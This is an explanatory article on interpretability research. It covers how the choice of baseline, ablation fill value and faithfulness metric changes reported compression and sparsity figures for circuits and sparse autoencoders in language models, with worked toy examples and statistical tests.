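# How the choice of baseline shapes compression and sparsity claims in interpretability research

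## What is a small circuit being compared with?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. In many of its best-known results, researchers report that a small subset of the network's parts, called a "circuit", produces most of a chosen behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. The subset may be 26 attention heads, 68 connections, or a couple of hundred neurons.

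Whether a circuit is small depends on what it is compared with. Researchers compare circuits with the whole model, with random subsets of it, with the subset picked by a ranking that takes little compute, with circuits built from a different kind of part, and with networks that never learned the task. Papers call nearly all of these "baselines". The choice matters a good deal. One well-known circuit is either 5.5 times or about 90 times smaller than the model that contains it, depending only on how one counts.

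### The model as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps as a series of additions. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks take turns reading from it and adding their output back. An attention layer contains several heads, which independently move information between positions. An MLP block works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a wide layer of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities.

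Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a late head contains the output of every earlier head and MLP block as a separate term. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output feeds another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 12 MLP blocks. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) counted about 32,000 edges in it. They also treat choosing how fine to make the graph as a separate step, after choosing a behaviour and before searching for a circuit. A node can be a whole head, a single neuron, or a head at one token position. Any such unit, including an edge, is called a "component".

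A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The term comes from work on image classifiers, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied the term to coarser components in a language model. In their task, indirect object identification, GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The task score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, and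 the full model averages 3.56.

### Running a circuit on its own

A circuit specified as a list of 26 heads cannot run on its own. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) points out that each component in the circuit still needs inputs from components outside it, so something has to supply those inputs. In ablation, the researcher runs the model on a sentence and replaces the activation of each component outside the circuit (the output it produces on that sentence) with a fill value. Components inside the circuit compute as usual from whatever inputs they receive. The score of this altered run is the circuit's score.

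The simplest replacement for a component's activation is zero. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant. They instead used each head's mean activation over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but have no right answer. Conmy and colleagues preferred the component's activation on a different input, such as a sentence with other names. Researchers can also optimise a constant to do as little damage as possible. These choices can push the same circuit's score above 100% or below 0%, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024).

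When the researcher ablates every component, what remains is the empty circuit, and its score need not be zero. It marks the bottom of the scale. Writing m(C) for the circuit's score, m(M) for the full model's and m(∅) for the empty circuit's, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means it matches the full model. Suppose the full model scores 10 and the circuit scores 9. Faithfulness is 0.9 if the empty circuit scores 0 but 0.8 if it scores 5, even though the scores of the circuit and the full model are the same in both cases.

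Completeness turns the test round. The researcher ablates the circuit, keeps everything outside it (written M∖C), and computes the same ratio:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Despite its name, a good completeness score is near zero, because that means the rest of the model cannot do the task without the circuit. A circuit can reproduce the behaviour and still fail this test if it leaves out backup components that the model can fall back on. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over the copying.

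Published "faithfulness" figures do not all follow this formula, so a score of 0.1 can be excellent in one paper and poor in another. Wang and colleagues reported the difference between the model's performance and the circuit's, for which smaller is better. Their difference was 0.46 out of 3.56, meaning the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Shi and colleagues also use a measure on which lower is better, and Conmy and colleagues use the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's.

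Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observed in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc and use it both to find the components that help with a task and to find every component that affects it, including those that hurt. A circuit that leaves out the components that hurt scores above 1, which is good if the goal is strong performance but poor if the goal is to copy the model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), for example, reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one kind of garden-path sentence (a sentence whose opening misleads the reader about its grammar).

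A circuit with higher faithfulness than another of equal size is not necessarily the better one either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edits reference circuits for known mechanisms into rivals of the same size. Some edited circuits scored higher on faithfulness than the reference circuit but reproduced substantially less of the model's behaviour on fresh data. Most size comparisons still rely on faithfulness, so this caution applies to all of those.

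The compression ratio is the size of the baseline divided by the size of the circuit, at a stated faithfulness. The faithfulness has to be stated because a researcher who accepts a lower score can usually report a smaller circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) aims for circuits with 1–2% of a model's edges that recover at least 85% of its performance, which is a compression ratio of 50 to 100 against the whole model. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and compute the area under the resulting curve, so they don't have to pick a single target.

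### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers also make claims about small parts of a model using probes. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, trained to read some property from a model's activations. To test whether a layer carries information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a researcher records the layer's activations on sentences of both kinds, trains the probe on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because the probe isn't part of the model. The result becomes a claim about a small part when the probe reads only a few neurons, or when the researcher prunes the network first. Conmy and colleagues adapted a method of the second kind, Subnetwork Probing, which looks for a sparse subnetwork whose activations still contain linguistic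 information that a linear probe can extract. Both size and accuracy need a baseline, which for accuracy might be the result of always guessing the more common answer or of using the same probe on an untrained network.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations in terms of a large learned dictionary. It responds to the difficulty that single neurons often fire for several unrelated things. In the version of Marks and colleagues, an activation vector x becomes

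x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned, called a "feature"; each f is the strength of that feature on the current token; and b is a constant. Marks and colleagues use dictionaries with 64 times as many features as x has dimensions, but a penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero. The number of non-zero strengths on a token is called the L0. Features can replace neurons as the components of a circuit. They don't reconstruct x exactly, and the error term accounts for 1–15% of its variance, so Marks and colleagues also allow error terms as nodes in their circuits. "Sparse" can therefore mean either that few features are active on a token or that a circuit contains few features, and a low L0 does not guarantee a small circuit.

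### Five uses of "baseline"

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use "baseline" in three ways. They "normalise by a baseline value", which is the empty-circuit score. They call the kind of neuron that earlier researchers compared with SAE features a "baseline comparison". They also use a "zero baseline" to compute attribution scores, which are fast, usually gradient-based estimates of how much each component affects the output. Here the baseline is the activation from which the calculation starts. Each use is clear in context, but readers can get confused when they carry a ratio from one paper to another, because the literature makes five different comparisons.

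One kind of baseline is the fill value, which replaces the activations of components outside the circuit, together with the score that the empty circuit gets with that value. This baseline only sets the zero point of the faithfulness scale and is not an alternative to the circuit, but the zero point affects how many components a circuit needs to reach a target score. The starting point of an attribution calculation is a similar baseline, but it affects which components a method selects, not how the result is scored.

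A reference subset, by contrast, is a real alternative to the circuit, made of components from the same model, counted in the same units and tested under the same ablation. It may be random. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each circuit with 100 random edge sets of the same size. It may be ranked, which means the researcher gives each component an easy-to-compute score and takes the top scorers. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, divide circuit discovery into scoring the components and selecting among them, and a ranked subset makes the selection step trivial. Or it may be the best subset, the smallest that reaches the target. Nobody can find the best subset of a real model by brute force, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

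Researchers also choose comparison circuits by hand. The "baseline circuit" of Wang and colleagues is a simplified version of their full circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46, and only tests of completeness revealed its weakness. Researchers can compare a circuit with any reference subset on faithfulness at a fixed size, or on size at a fixed level of faithfulness. *MechRL* (2026) compares circuits at matched faithfulness, where smaller is better, and separately swaps in a random subgraph of the same size to check that which edges are included matters, not just how many.

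The measured size of a circuit depends on the unit being counted. Two hundred neurons and two hundred SAE features are different amounts of a model, and even "neuron" is ambiguous. Arora and colleagues obtained circuits about a hundred times smaller by taking MLP activations before the block's final projection instead of after it. To put different units on one scale, Mueller and colleagues count a node as all its outgoing edges and a neuron as the corresponding fraction of its block's edges. Circuits made of whole nodes did poorly in their benchmark, and they suggest this conversion rule as the likely reason. The rule is reasonable, but it is a convention, and a different one would change the results of the comparison.

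Another kind of baseline replaces the model. An untrained network has the same architecture but random weights, so if a method finds equally small circuits there, or a probe reads a property equally well, the finding does not depend on what the model learned in training. A replacement model can also contain a known circuit, which lets researchers check whether a method or a test recovers it. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification, and Shi and colleagues used small transformers compiled from hand-written programs.

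Finally, a circuit's reported share of the model depends on the total in the denominator. The 26 heads of Wang and colleagues are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, a compression ratio of 5.5. Their introduction gives 1.1%, a ratio of about 90, because it counts pairs of a head and a token position. A sentence of sixteen tokens has 2,304 such pairs. Both figures are correct. The finer count adds information, since a head that matters at only one position is a more specific finding than a head that matters everywhere, but it also makes the total grow with the length of the sentence.

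A circuit's share of the model also depends on what the total leaves out. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running when they tested their circuit, but did not count the blocks as part of it. When they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Marks and colleagues similarly leave everything before layer 2 intact when they measure faithfulness. Conmy and colleagues selected 68 edges for another task, or 0.2% of about 32,000. This total is counted differently again, so 0.2%, 1.1% and 18% are not directly comparable.

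### One circuit, four ratios

A toy model shows how far these comparisons can diverge. Its score is the sum of the contributions of ten components. Component A contributes 4, B 3 and C 2; D, E and F contribute 1 each; G and H contribute −1 each; I and J contribute nothing. The full model scores 10 and the empty circuit scores 0, so a circuit must score at least 9 to reach the target faithfulness of 0.9. A circuit-finding method reports A, B, C and I, which together score exactly 9.

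| Compared with | Components it needs to reach 9 | Compression ratio of the reported circuit | Claim the figure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 10 | 10/4 = 2.5 | Most of the behaviour survives without most of the components |
| Random subsets | 9, on average | 9/4 = 2.25 | Which components one keeps matters, beyond how many |
| Ranking by activation size (J, A, B, I, C, …) | 5 | 5/4 = 1.25 | The method finds a smaller circuit than this cheap rule |
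| The best subset (A, B, C) | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | The circuit is a third larger than necessary |

The figure of 2.5 is the easiest to obtain and the least informative about the method. Any rule that can discard something and still reach the target will score above 1, and even random choice scores 10/9.

The random figure is an average. Each component is equally likely to be selected and the contributions sum to 10, so a random subset of k components scores k on average, and the average reaches 9 at nine components. Comparing subsets of the same size is more informative. Random subsets of four components score 4 on average, and only 8 of the 210 possible subsets, including the reported circuit, score 9 or more. This is good evidence that the method has found components that matter, but not that all four do, and component I plainly does not.

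The 1.25 figure depends on which ranking the researcher chose as the baseline. Sorting by activation size puts J first because J has a large activation, though the output doesn't depend on it. Sorting by actual contribution would put A, B and C first and reach the target with those three components, fewer than the reported method needs. Only a comparison with the best subset shows that the circuit includes a component it doesn't need, but researchers can seldom make that comparison in a real model.

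If the researcher counts each component separately at fifteen token positions, and each member of the circuit matters at only one position, the ratio to the whole model in the first row rises from 2.5 to 150/4, or 37.5, although the circuit is no better and component I is still useless. The choice of faithfulness target also affects which circuits qualify. A to F together score 12, a faithfulness of 1.2, which meets a target of "at least 0.9" but not one of "within 0.1 of the full model". The table has no row for a change of unit or an untrained model, because either would replace the ten components with a different set.

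The example is simpler than real networks in that its contributions add, so faithfulness and completeness must sum to 1, and the reported circuit has a completeness of 0.1. Backup heads break this additivity. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of GPT-2's performance on the name task disappears when one replaces a group of heads' activations with those from another prompt. The name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74, so a ranking by separate effects would put the backups first. Holding selected later components at their original values, so that they could not compensate, reversed the order, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. In such a model, no list of individual contributions yields the best subset, and the numbers in the table's middle column have to come from running the sets themselves.

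## How does the method of removing components change the score?

The fill value affects faithfulness partly by setting the empty-circuit score. It also determines what input the circuit's own components receive, and so how well they perform.

### What each fill value removes

In a simplified example, an attention head outputs a single number, which is 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular. (Real heads output vectors.) Later components have adapted to the head's average output of 5 and respond to the difference from it. The score is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, and the full model scores 2 on every sentence.

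Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0. This removes the information about the subject, but it also removes the constant 5 that later components rely on. Those components then receive a value that never occurred in training, and their response is hard to predict. With every component set to 0, a language model can do worse than random guessing.

Mean ablation sets the output to 5, the average over some reference set of sentences. Later components still receive the usual constant but no information about this particular subject, so the empty circuit scores 0, which is chance. The reference set matters because an average over sentences that all end just before a name preserves the information that a name comes next, while an average over general text mostly loses it.

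Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input. Researchers often choose a counterfactual input, which differs from the original only in the detail under study. For a plural sentence, this would be the same sentence in the singular, on which the head outputs 4. That value is ordinary for the head but favors the wrong answer. Resampling every component has the same effect as giving the model the singular sentence, so the score is −2. A counterfactual with no right answer, like the three-name sentences of Wang and colleagues, would give a score near 0. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use "resample" only for an input drawn at random from the task and call the paired version counterfactual ablation.

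Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, which the researcher finds by training. In this example the optimal constant is 5, the same as the mean, but in a real network the two can differ a good deal. When every component is set to its optimal constant, the empty circuit gives the best prediction that the model can produce without the input.

If the full model scores 2 and a circuit scores 1, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.5 when the empty circuit scores 0 and 0.75 when it scores −2. In practice, changing the ablation method would also change the circuit's own score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found a real case in Pythia-2.8B, which can name the sport a famous athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it picked the right sport out of three about 33% of the time,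 which is chance. When they instead resampled from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy was 0%, and the published circuit's accuracy also fell to 0%. This does not refute the researchers who discovered the circuit, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything the task needs.

### Retesting published circuits

Miller and colleagues list six choices in any ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what value to substitute for the ablated component's activation; which token positions to ablate; whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

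The indirect-object circuit's 87% score was measured by mean-ablating heads at particular token positions. But Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of edges, and ablating heads also keeps edges outside the circuit whenever they connect two surviving heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges instead, the circuit recovered close to 150% of the model's logit difference. This more precise test gave a higher score but showed a worse match to the model, because the circuit now preferred the right name much more strongly than the model does.

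The score also depends on how it is averaged. The 87% is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure, because the denominator is tiny when the full model barely prefers the right name. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

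The docstring circuit did lose faithfulness. It predicts the next argument's name in a Python function's documentation, and was found in a four-layer model without MLP blocks. In the original test, which resampled heads at all token positions, the circuit was right on 58% of prompts, slightly more than the full model's 56%. Its discoverers had also specified edges and token positions. When Miller and colleagues kept the circuit's components only at the specified positions, the score dropped sharply whether they ablated heads or edges, which suggests that important computation happens at positions the circuit leaves out. Using mean activations instead of resampled ones raised the edge-level score again.

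A reasonable rule for edges and positions is to test the circuit as its discoverers specified it, but no such rule determines the fill value. Miller and colleagues show why with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling therefore leaves that information intact and the circuit doesn't need the edge, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the edge necessary. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit while searching with methods based on resampling, and all three of their methods appeared to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search as for defining the true circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

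They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". Zero ablation is appropriate if a researcher wants the indirect-object circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name next, while mean ablation is appropriate if the researcher takes that for granted and asks only how the model picks the right name. So the best subset for a behaviour, and therefore its size, is undefined until someone states the fill value.

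Later experiments suggest that the problem is worst for the smallest circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found docstring circuits in larger models using counterfactual inputs and then retested them under mean ablation. A 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, though a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. In models without the paper's special training, the circuits that survived a change of fill value generally kept most of the graph. A smaller circuit leaves more of the network running on fill values, so the largest compression ratios are likely to be the ones that depend most on the ablation method.

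The fill value can also change a paper's qualitative findings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits do better on the band of inputs they were extracted from. Under resample ablation, they had a small, statistically significant advantage on that band in every model. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation, it reversed in two models.

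### Choosing the least damaging constant

Li and Janson start from a question: how well could the model have done without this component? They argue that replacing an activation does two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that it never reached in training. Only deletion measures how important the component is. They therefore define the optimal constant a* for a component A as

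a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, M_A(X, a) is its output with A fixed at a, L measures how different the two outputs are, and E averages over the task's inputs. The minimum is the loss gap, the damage that remains even with the best constant.

No fill value chosen independently of the input can produce a smaller gap than a*. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can at best tie with a*. Randomly resampling the value gives an average of the gaps for different constants, which can't be smaller than the gap for the best constant. All of these methods remove all the information the component carried about the input, so any damage beyond that done by a* must come from spoofing. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, whose fill value depends on the input and may carry useful information about it.

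For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the gap under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under random resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By this measure, at least two thirds of the harm measured with the older methods for a typical component comes from the fill value.

Li and Janson then searched for circuits under each kind of ablation. At 1,000 edges, the circuits they found with optimal ablation had a loss gap 32% lower than those found with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with random resampling. The fill value also changed how the hand-built circuits compared with those found by search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower than the hand-built indirect-object circuit. Under the other methods, searches found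 circuits with fewer edges and a gap 84–85% lower than the hand-built one. Results were similar for a task in which the model completes a span of years with a later date.

They take this as evidence for optimal ablation, because researchers built the manual circuits carefully and a good test should score them highly. The argument is plausible but depends on the manual circuits being nearly right. A constant trained on the task can contain information about the task, such as a general bias toward predicting names, even though it contains none about the particular sentence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the constants supplying what the circuit lacks. Whether that is a flaw depends, again, on whether the circuit is supposed to explain what the constants supply.

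Fill values also affect how a method ranks components, and therefore which ranked subsets researchers compare circuits with. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, then checked how well the ranking identified the known backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation.

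### The same problem in sparse autoencoders

Researchers test an SAE by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. The usual summary is "loss recovered". In the version that *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses, it equals

loss recovered = (loss with zero ablation − loss with the SAE) / (loss with zero ablation − normal loss)

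An SAE can be scored with the faithfulness formula by putting the SAE in place of the circuit. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and the loss with the SAE is 3.1. If zero ablation gives a loss of 12.0, the SAE recovers 8.9 of the 9.0 increase in loss, or 98.9%. If mean ablation gives a loss of 6.0, the SAE recovers 2.9 of 3.0, or 96.7%. Switching from zero to mean ablation triples the reported shortfall from 1.1% to 3.3%, although the SAE and its effect on the model are the same.

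The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measure from zero ablation, while *SharedSAE* (2026) measures from the dataset mean. How much this choice matters depends on where the SAE is in the model. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, an SAE on the MLP layer of a one-layer model recovered 92% of the loss relative to zero ablation, and replacing the activations with their mean recovered 25%. Measured from the mean, the SAE's score is only slightly lower, at (92 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 89%. The choice matters more in the residual stream, which carries all the information that later layers receive from earlier ones. Ablating it damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

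In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) objected to the score for this reason and proposed measuring how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures are compatible because late in training a model needs a great deal of compute for a small reduction in loss.

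*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes the measure as rarely reported and cites only one known earlier use, by Gao and colleagues. The paper splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces, estimates how important each piece is for each token, and runs the model with unimportant pieces weakened or removed. It then finds the point in the model's training at which the loss was equally high. The table compares these results with the loss recovered for the same runs if the zero point were uniform guessing among the model's 50,277 tokens, which gives a loss of about 10.8.

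| Pieces kept | Loss (normally 2.71) | Loss recovered from uniform guessing | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| All, but scaled down at random within limits set by importance | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The four runs look almost equally good in the third column but differ clearly in the fourth. However, the compute measure requires a training curve or a set of smaller models, which outside researchers often lack. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that using the measure to compare different models also assumes their developers trained them about equally efficiently. That paper's figures are also not directly comparable with GPT-4's 10%, because Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer, while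 the later paper decomposed weight matrices throughout the model.

A simpler option is to report the increase in loss, which is 0.1 in the first example whatever the fill value. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) and *Gemma Scope* (2024) use this as their main measure of how well an SAE preserves the model's behaviour. This measure has no arbitrary zero point, but a reader still has to know the model to judge whether 0.1 is a lot.

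### Which fill value to use

Zero ablation needs no reference data and is the most demanding test, because the circuit must reproduce the behaviour without constants supplied from outside. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. A high score under zero ablation can also mislead. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a rival selection of heads in a Llama model that preserved accuracy well when every other head was set to zero, yet removing the selected heads did much less harm than removing the circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have only stopped them from interfering.

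Mean ablation suits questions about one narrow step in a behaviour. An empty circuit, with every component ablated, usually scores near chance, so the scale is easy to read. But the model may never produce the average activation itself, and averaging removes variation that the model might use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that stricter tests based on resampling were much harder for its circuits to pass. It defends mean ablation partly by arguing that the method leads to much more complete circuits than patching in activations from another input.

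Counterfactual inputs supply activations the model really produces, and they isolate the detail under study most precisely. However, they push the model towards a particular wrong answer and require matched pairs of sentences, which are easy to write for name puzzles but hard to write for open-ended behaviour. Optimal ablation needs no pairs and does less damage than replacing components with any other constant, but the researcher has to retrain the constants for each candidate circuit, which rules it out for search methods that test thousands of edges one at a time.

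Ratios computed under different fill values are not comparable, and for circuits there is no way to convert between them. Loss recovered scores can be converted, because the fill value affects only the zero point. The conversion requires the normal loss, the loss with the SAE and both ablated losses, and the ranking of SAEs at the same place in the same model never changes. In a circuit experiment, the fill value also affects the circuit's own score, and usually the search that selected the circuit. A circuit that reaches 90% faithfulness with 1% of the edges under counterfactual ablation might need 5% under zero ablation, or might never reach 90%, and finding out would require a new experiment. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation for every circuit they evaluate, whether it consists of nodes or edges, and *Circuit Condensation* uses counterfactual inputs in every arm of its size comparisons.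 The ratios are therefore comparable within each paper but not between the two.

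## What does it show when a circuit beats random subsets?

After choosing an ablation method, researchers can compare a circuit with a reference subset of the same model. A random subset is the easiest to produce. If the circuit does no better than a random subset, the search for it has achieved nothing. Published circuits usually do better, even when half of their edges turn out to be unnecessary.

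### The comparison as a statistical test

Shi and colleagues gave the comparison a precise form, which they call the sufficiency test. They measure how far a circuit C is from the full model by F(C), the squared difference between the two task scores, averaged over inputs. A lower F is better. The test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers keep unless the data make it implausible:

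P( F(C) < F(R) ) < 0.9

The null hypothesis is that the circuit C comes closer to the model than a random circuit R less than 90% of the time. C passes if the data justify rejecting this hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues draw 100 random circuits from a reference distribution, which is a rule for generating them. For each circuit, they start with no edges, take a random walk through the model's graph from the input to the output, and add the edges along that path. They repeat this until the circuit has at least k edges. They then count how many C beats. If C's true rate of beating circuits from this distribution were exactly 90%, the count would follow a binomial distribution, with a 2.4% chance of being 96 or more and a 5.8% chance of being 95 or more. They use a 5% significance level, so C has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

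The test's difficulty depends on k, the size of the random circuits. Random circuits as small as C are the easiest to beat, while those with 90% of the model's edges are harder because they probably include most of C. A companion test, partial necessity, knocks out C or R instead of keeping it, and compares how far each removal moves the model from its normal behaviour.

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%), as an equally good model would. In the independence test, the model's scores with the circuit knocked out should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores on the same inputs. In the minimality test, removing any edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing a surplus edge would. To measure the effect of removing a surplus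 edge, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the new edges, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times depending on the circuit.

### Results for six circuits

Two of the six circuits come from small transformers compiled from programs, so their correct edges are known. Both circuits passed all three strict tests. The other four come from trained models. The docstring and indirect-object circuits perform the tasks described earlier. The induction circuit continues repeated text, completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", and the greater-than circuit completes a span of years with a later year.

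| Circuit | Inputs on which it outscores the model | Independence | Minimality | Size of random circuits it beats | Knockout does more harm than a random one of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% (fails) | Passes | Passes | 30% of the model | Yes |
| Docstring | 10% (fails) | Fails | Conflicting results | 30% of the model | Only if the random edges come from outside the circuit |
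| Indirect object | 24% (fails) | Fails | Fails | 90% of the model | Yes |
| Greater-than | 7% (fails) | Fails | Fails | 90% of the model | Yes |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main results list it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges matter significantly more than surplus edges.

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat the largest random circuits but failed every strict test. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with the least important, and found that about 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges could be removed without any loss of faithfulness. The random comparison did not reveal these surplus edges, just as it did not reveal the useless component I in the ten-component toy model. Without its surplus edges, the greater-than circuit would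 have had about twice the compression ratio.

Knocking out the whole model should do at least as much harm as knocking out a circuit alone. But in the tests, it did less for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits when the replacement values came from counterfactual inputs, though not when they were zero. Shi and colleagues suspect artifacts of the dataset, and they conclude that knockout effects alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

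The fill value suggests a likely mechanism. In the name task, the counterfactual sentence contains neither of the two scored names, so knocking out the whole model should leave it roughly neutral between them. Knocking out only the circuit leaves other components running on the original sentence, including any that lower the score, so the score can fall below neutral. In the toy model, removing everything lowers the score from 10 to 0, but removing only A to F leaves G and H, for a score of −2.

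### Why random subsets are easy to beat

Suppose a behaviour needs s particular edges and fails if any of them is missing. A random subset with a fraction p of the model's edges contains each needed edge with probability p, so in a large graph it contains all of them with a probability of about

p × p × … × p = pˢ

If a task needs ten edges, a random half of the model's edges includes all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 time in 1,000. The rest of the time it fails, and any circuit that contains the ten edges will beat it, whatever else the circuit contains.

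| Edges the behaviour needs | Random 3% of the model | Random 30% | Random 50% | Random 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 73% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 4% |

By this calculation, a circuit that includes every edge the behaviour depends on can beat random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, even if there are only three such edges. To beat random circuits containing 90% of the edges, there must be about thirty. The results for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits are therefore more impressive than those for the other two, but they still show little about how many unneeded edges a circuit has.

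The formula is only a guide because it assumes that edges enter independently, whereas Shi and colleagues build random circuits from whole paths. They therefore estimated directly how often a random circuit contains the reported one. If the reported circuit is the only way to produce the behaviour, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they contain it, and the two rates did follow a similar pattern. Real behaviours also tend to degrade gradually when an edge is missing, and backup heads can replace missing ones, which helps random subsets somewhat.

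The number of draws also limits the test. If a circuit beats all 100 random subsets, researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of random subsets would match it, but they cannot tell whether the true share is one in 100 or one in a million. In the example with ten needed edges, there is only about a 9% chance that any of 100 random halves of the model contains all ten. Showing with the same confidence that the share is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws without a match. Even a tiny share can include a vast number of subsets that match the circuit. GPT-2 small has about 3 × 10²⁸ subsets of 26 heads, and one in a million of these is still 3 × 10²².

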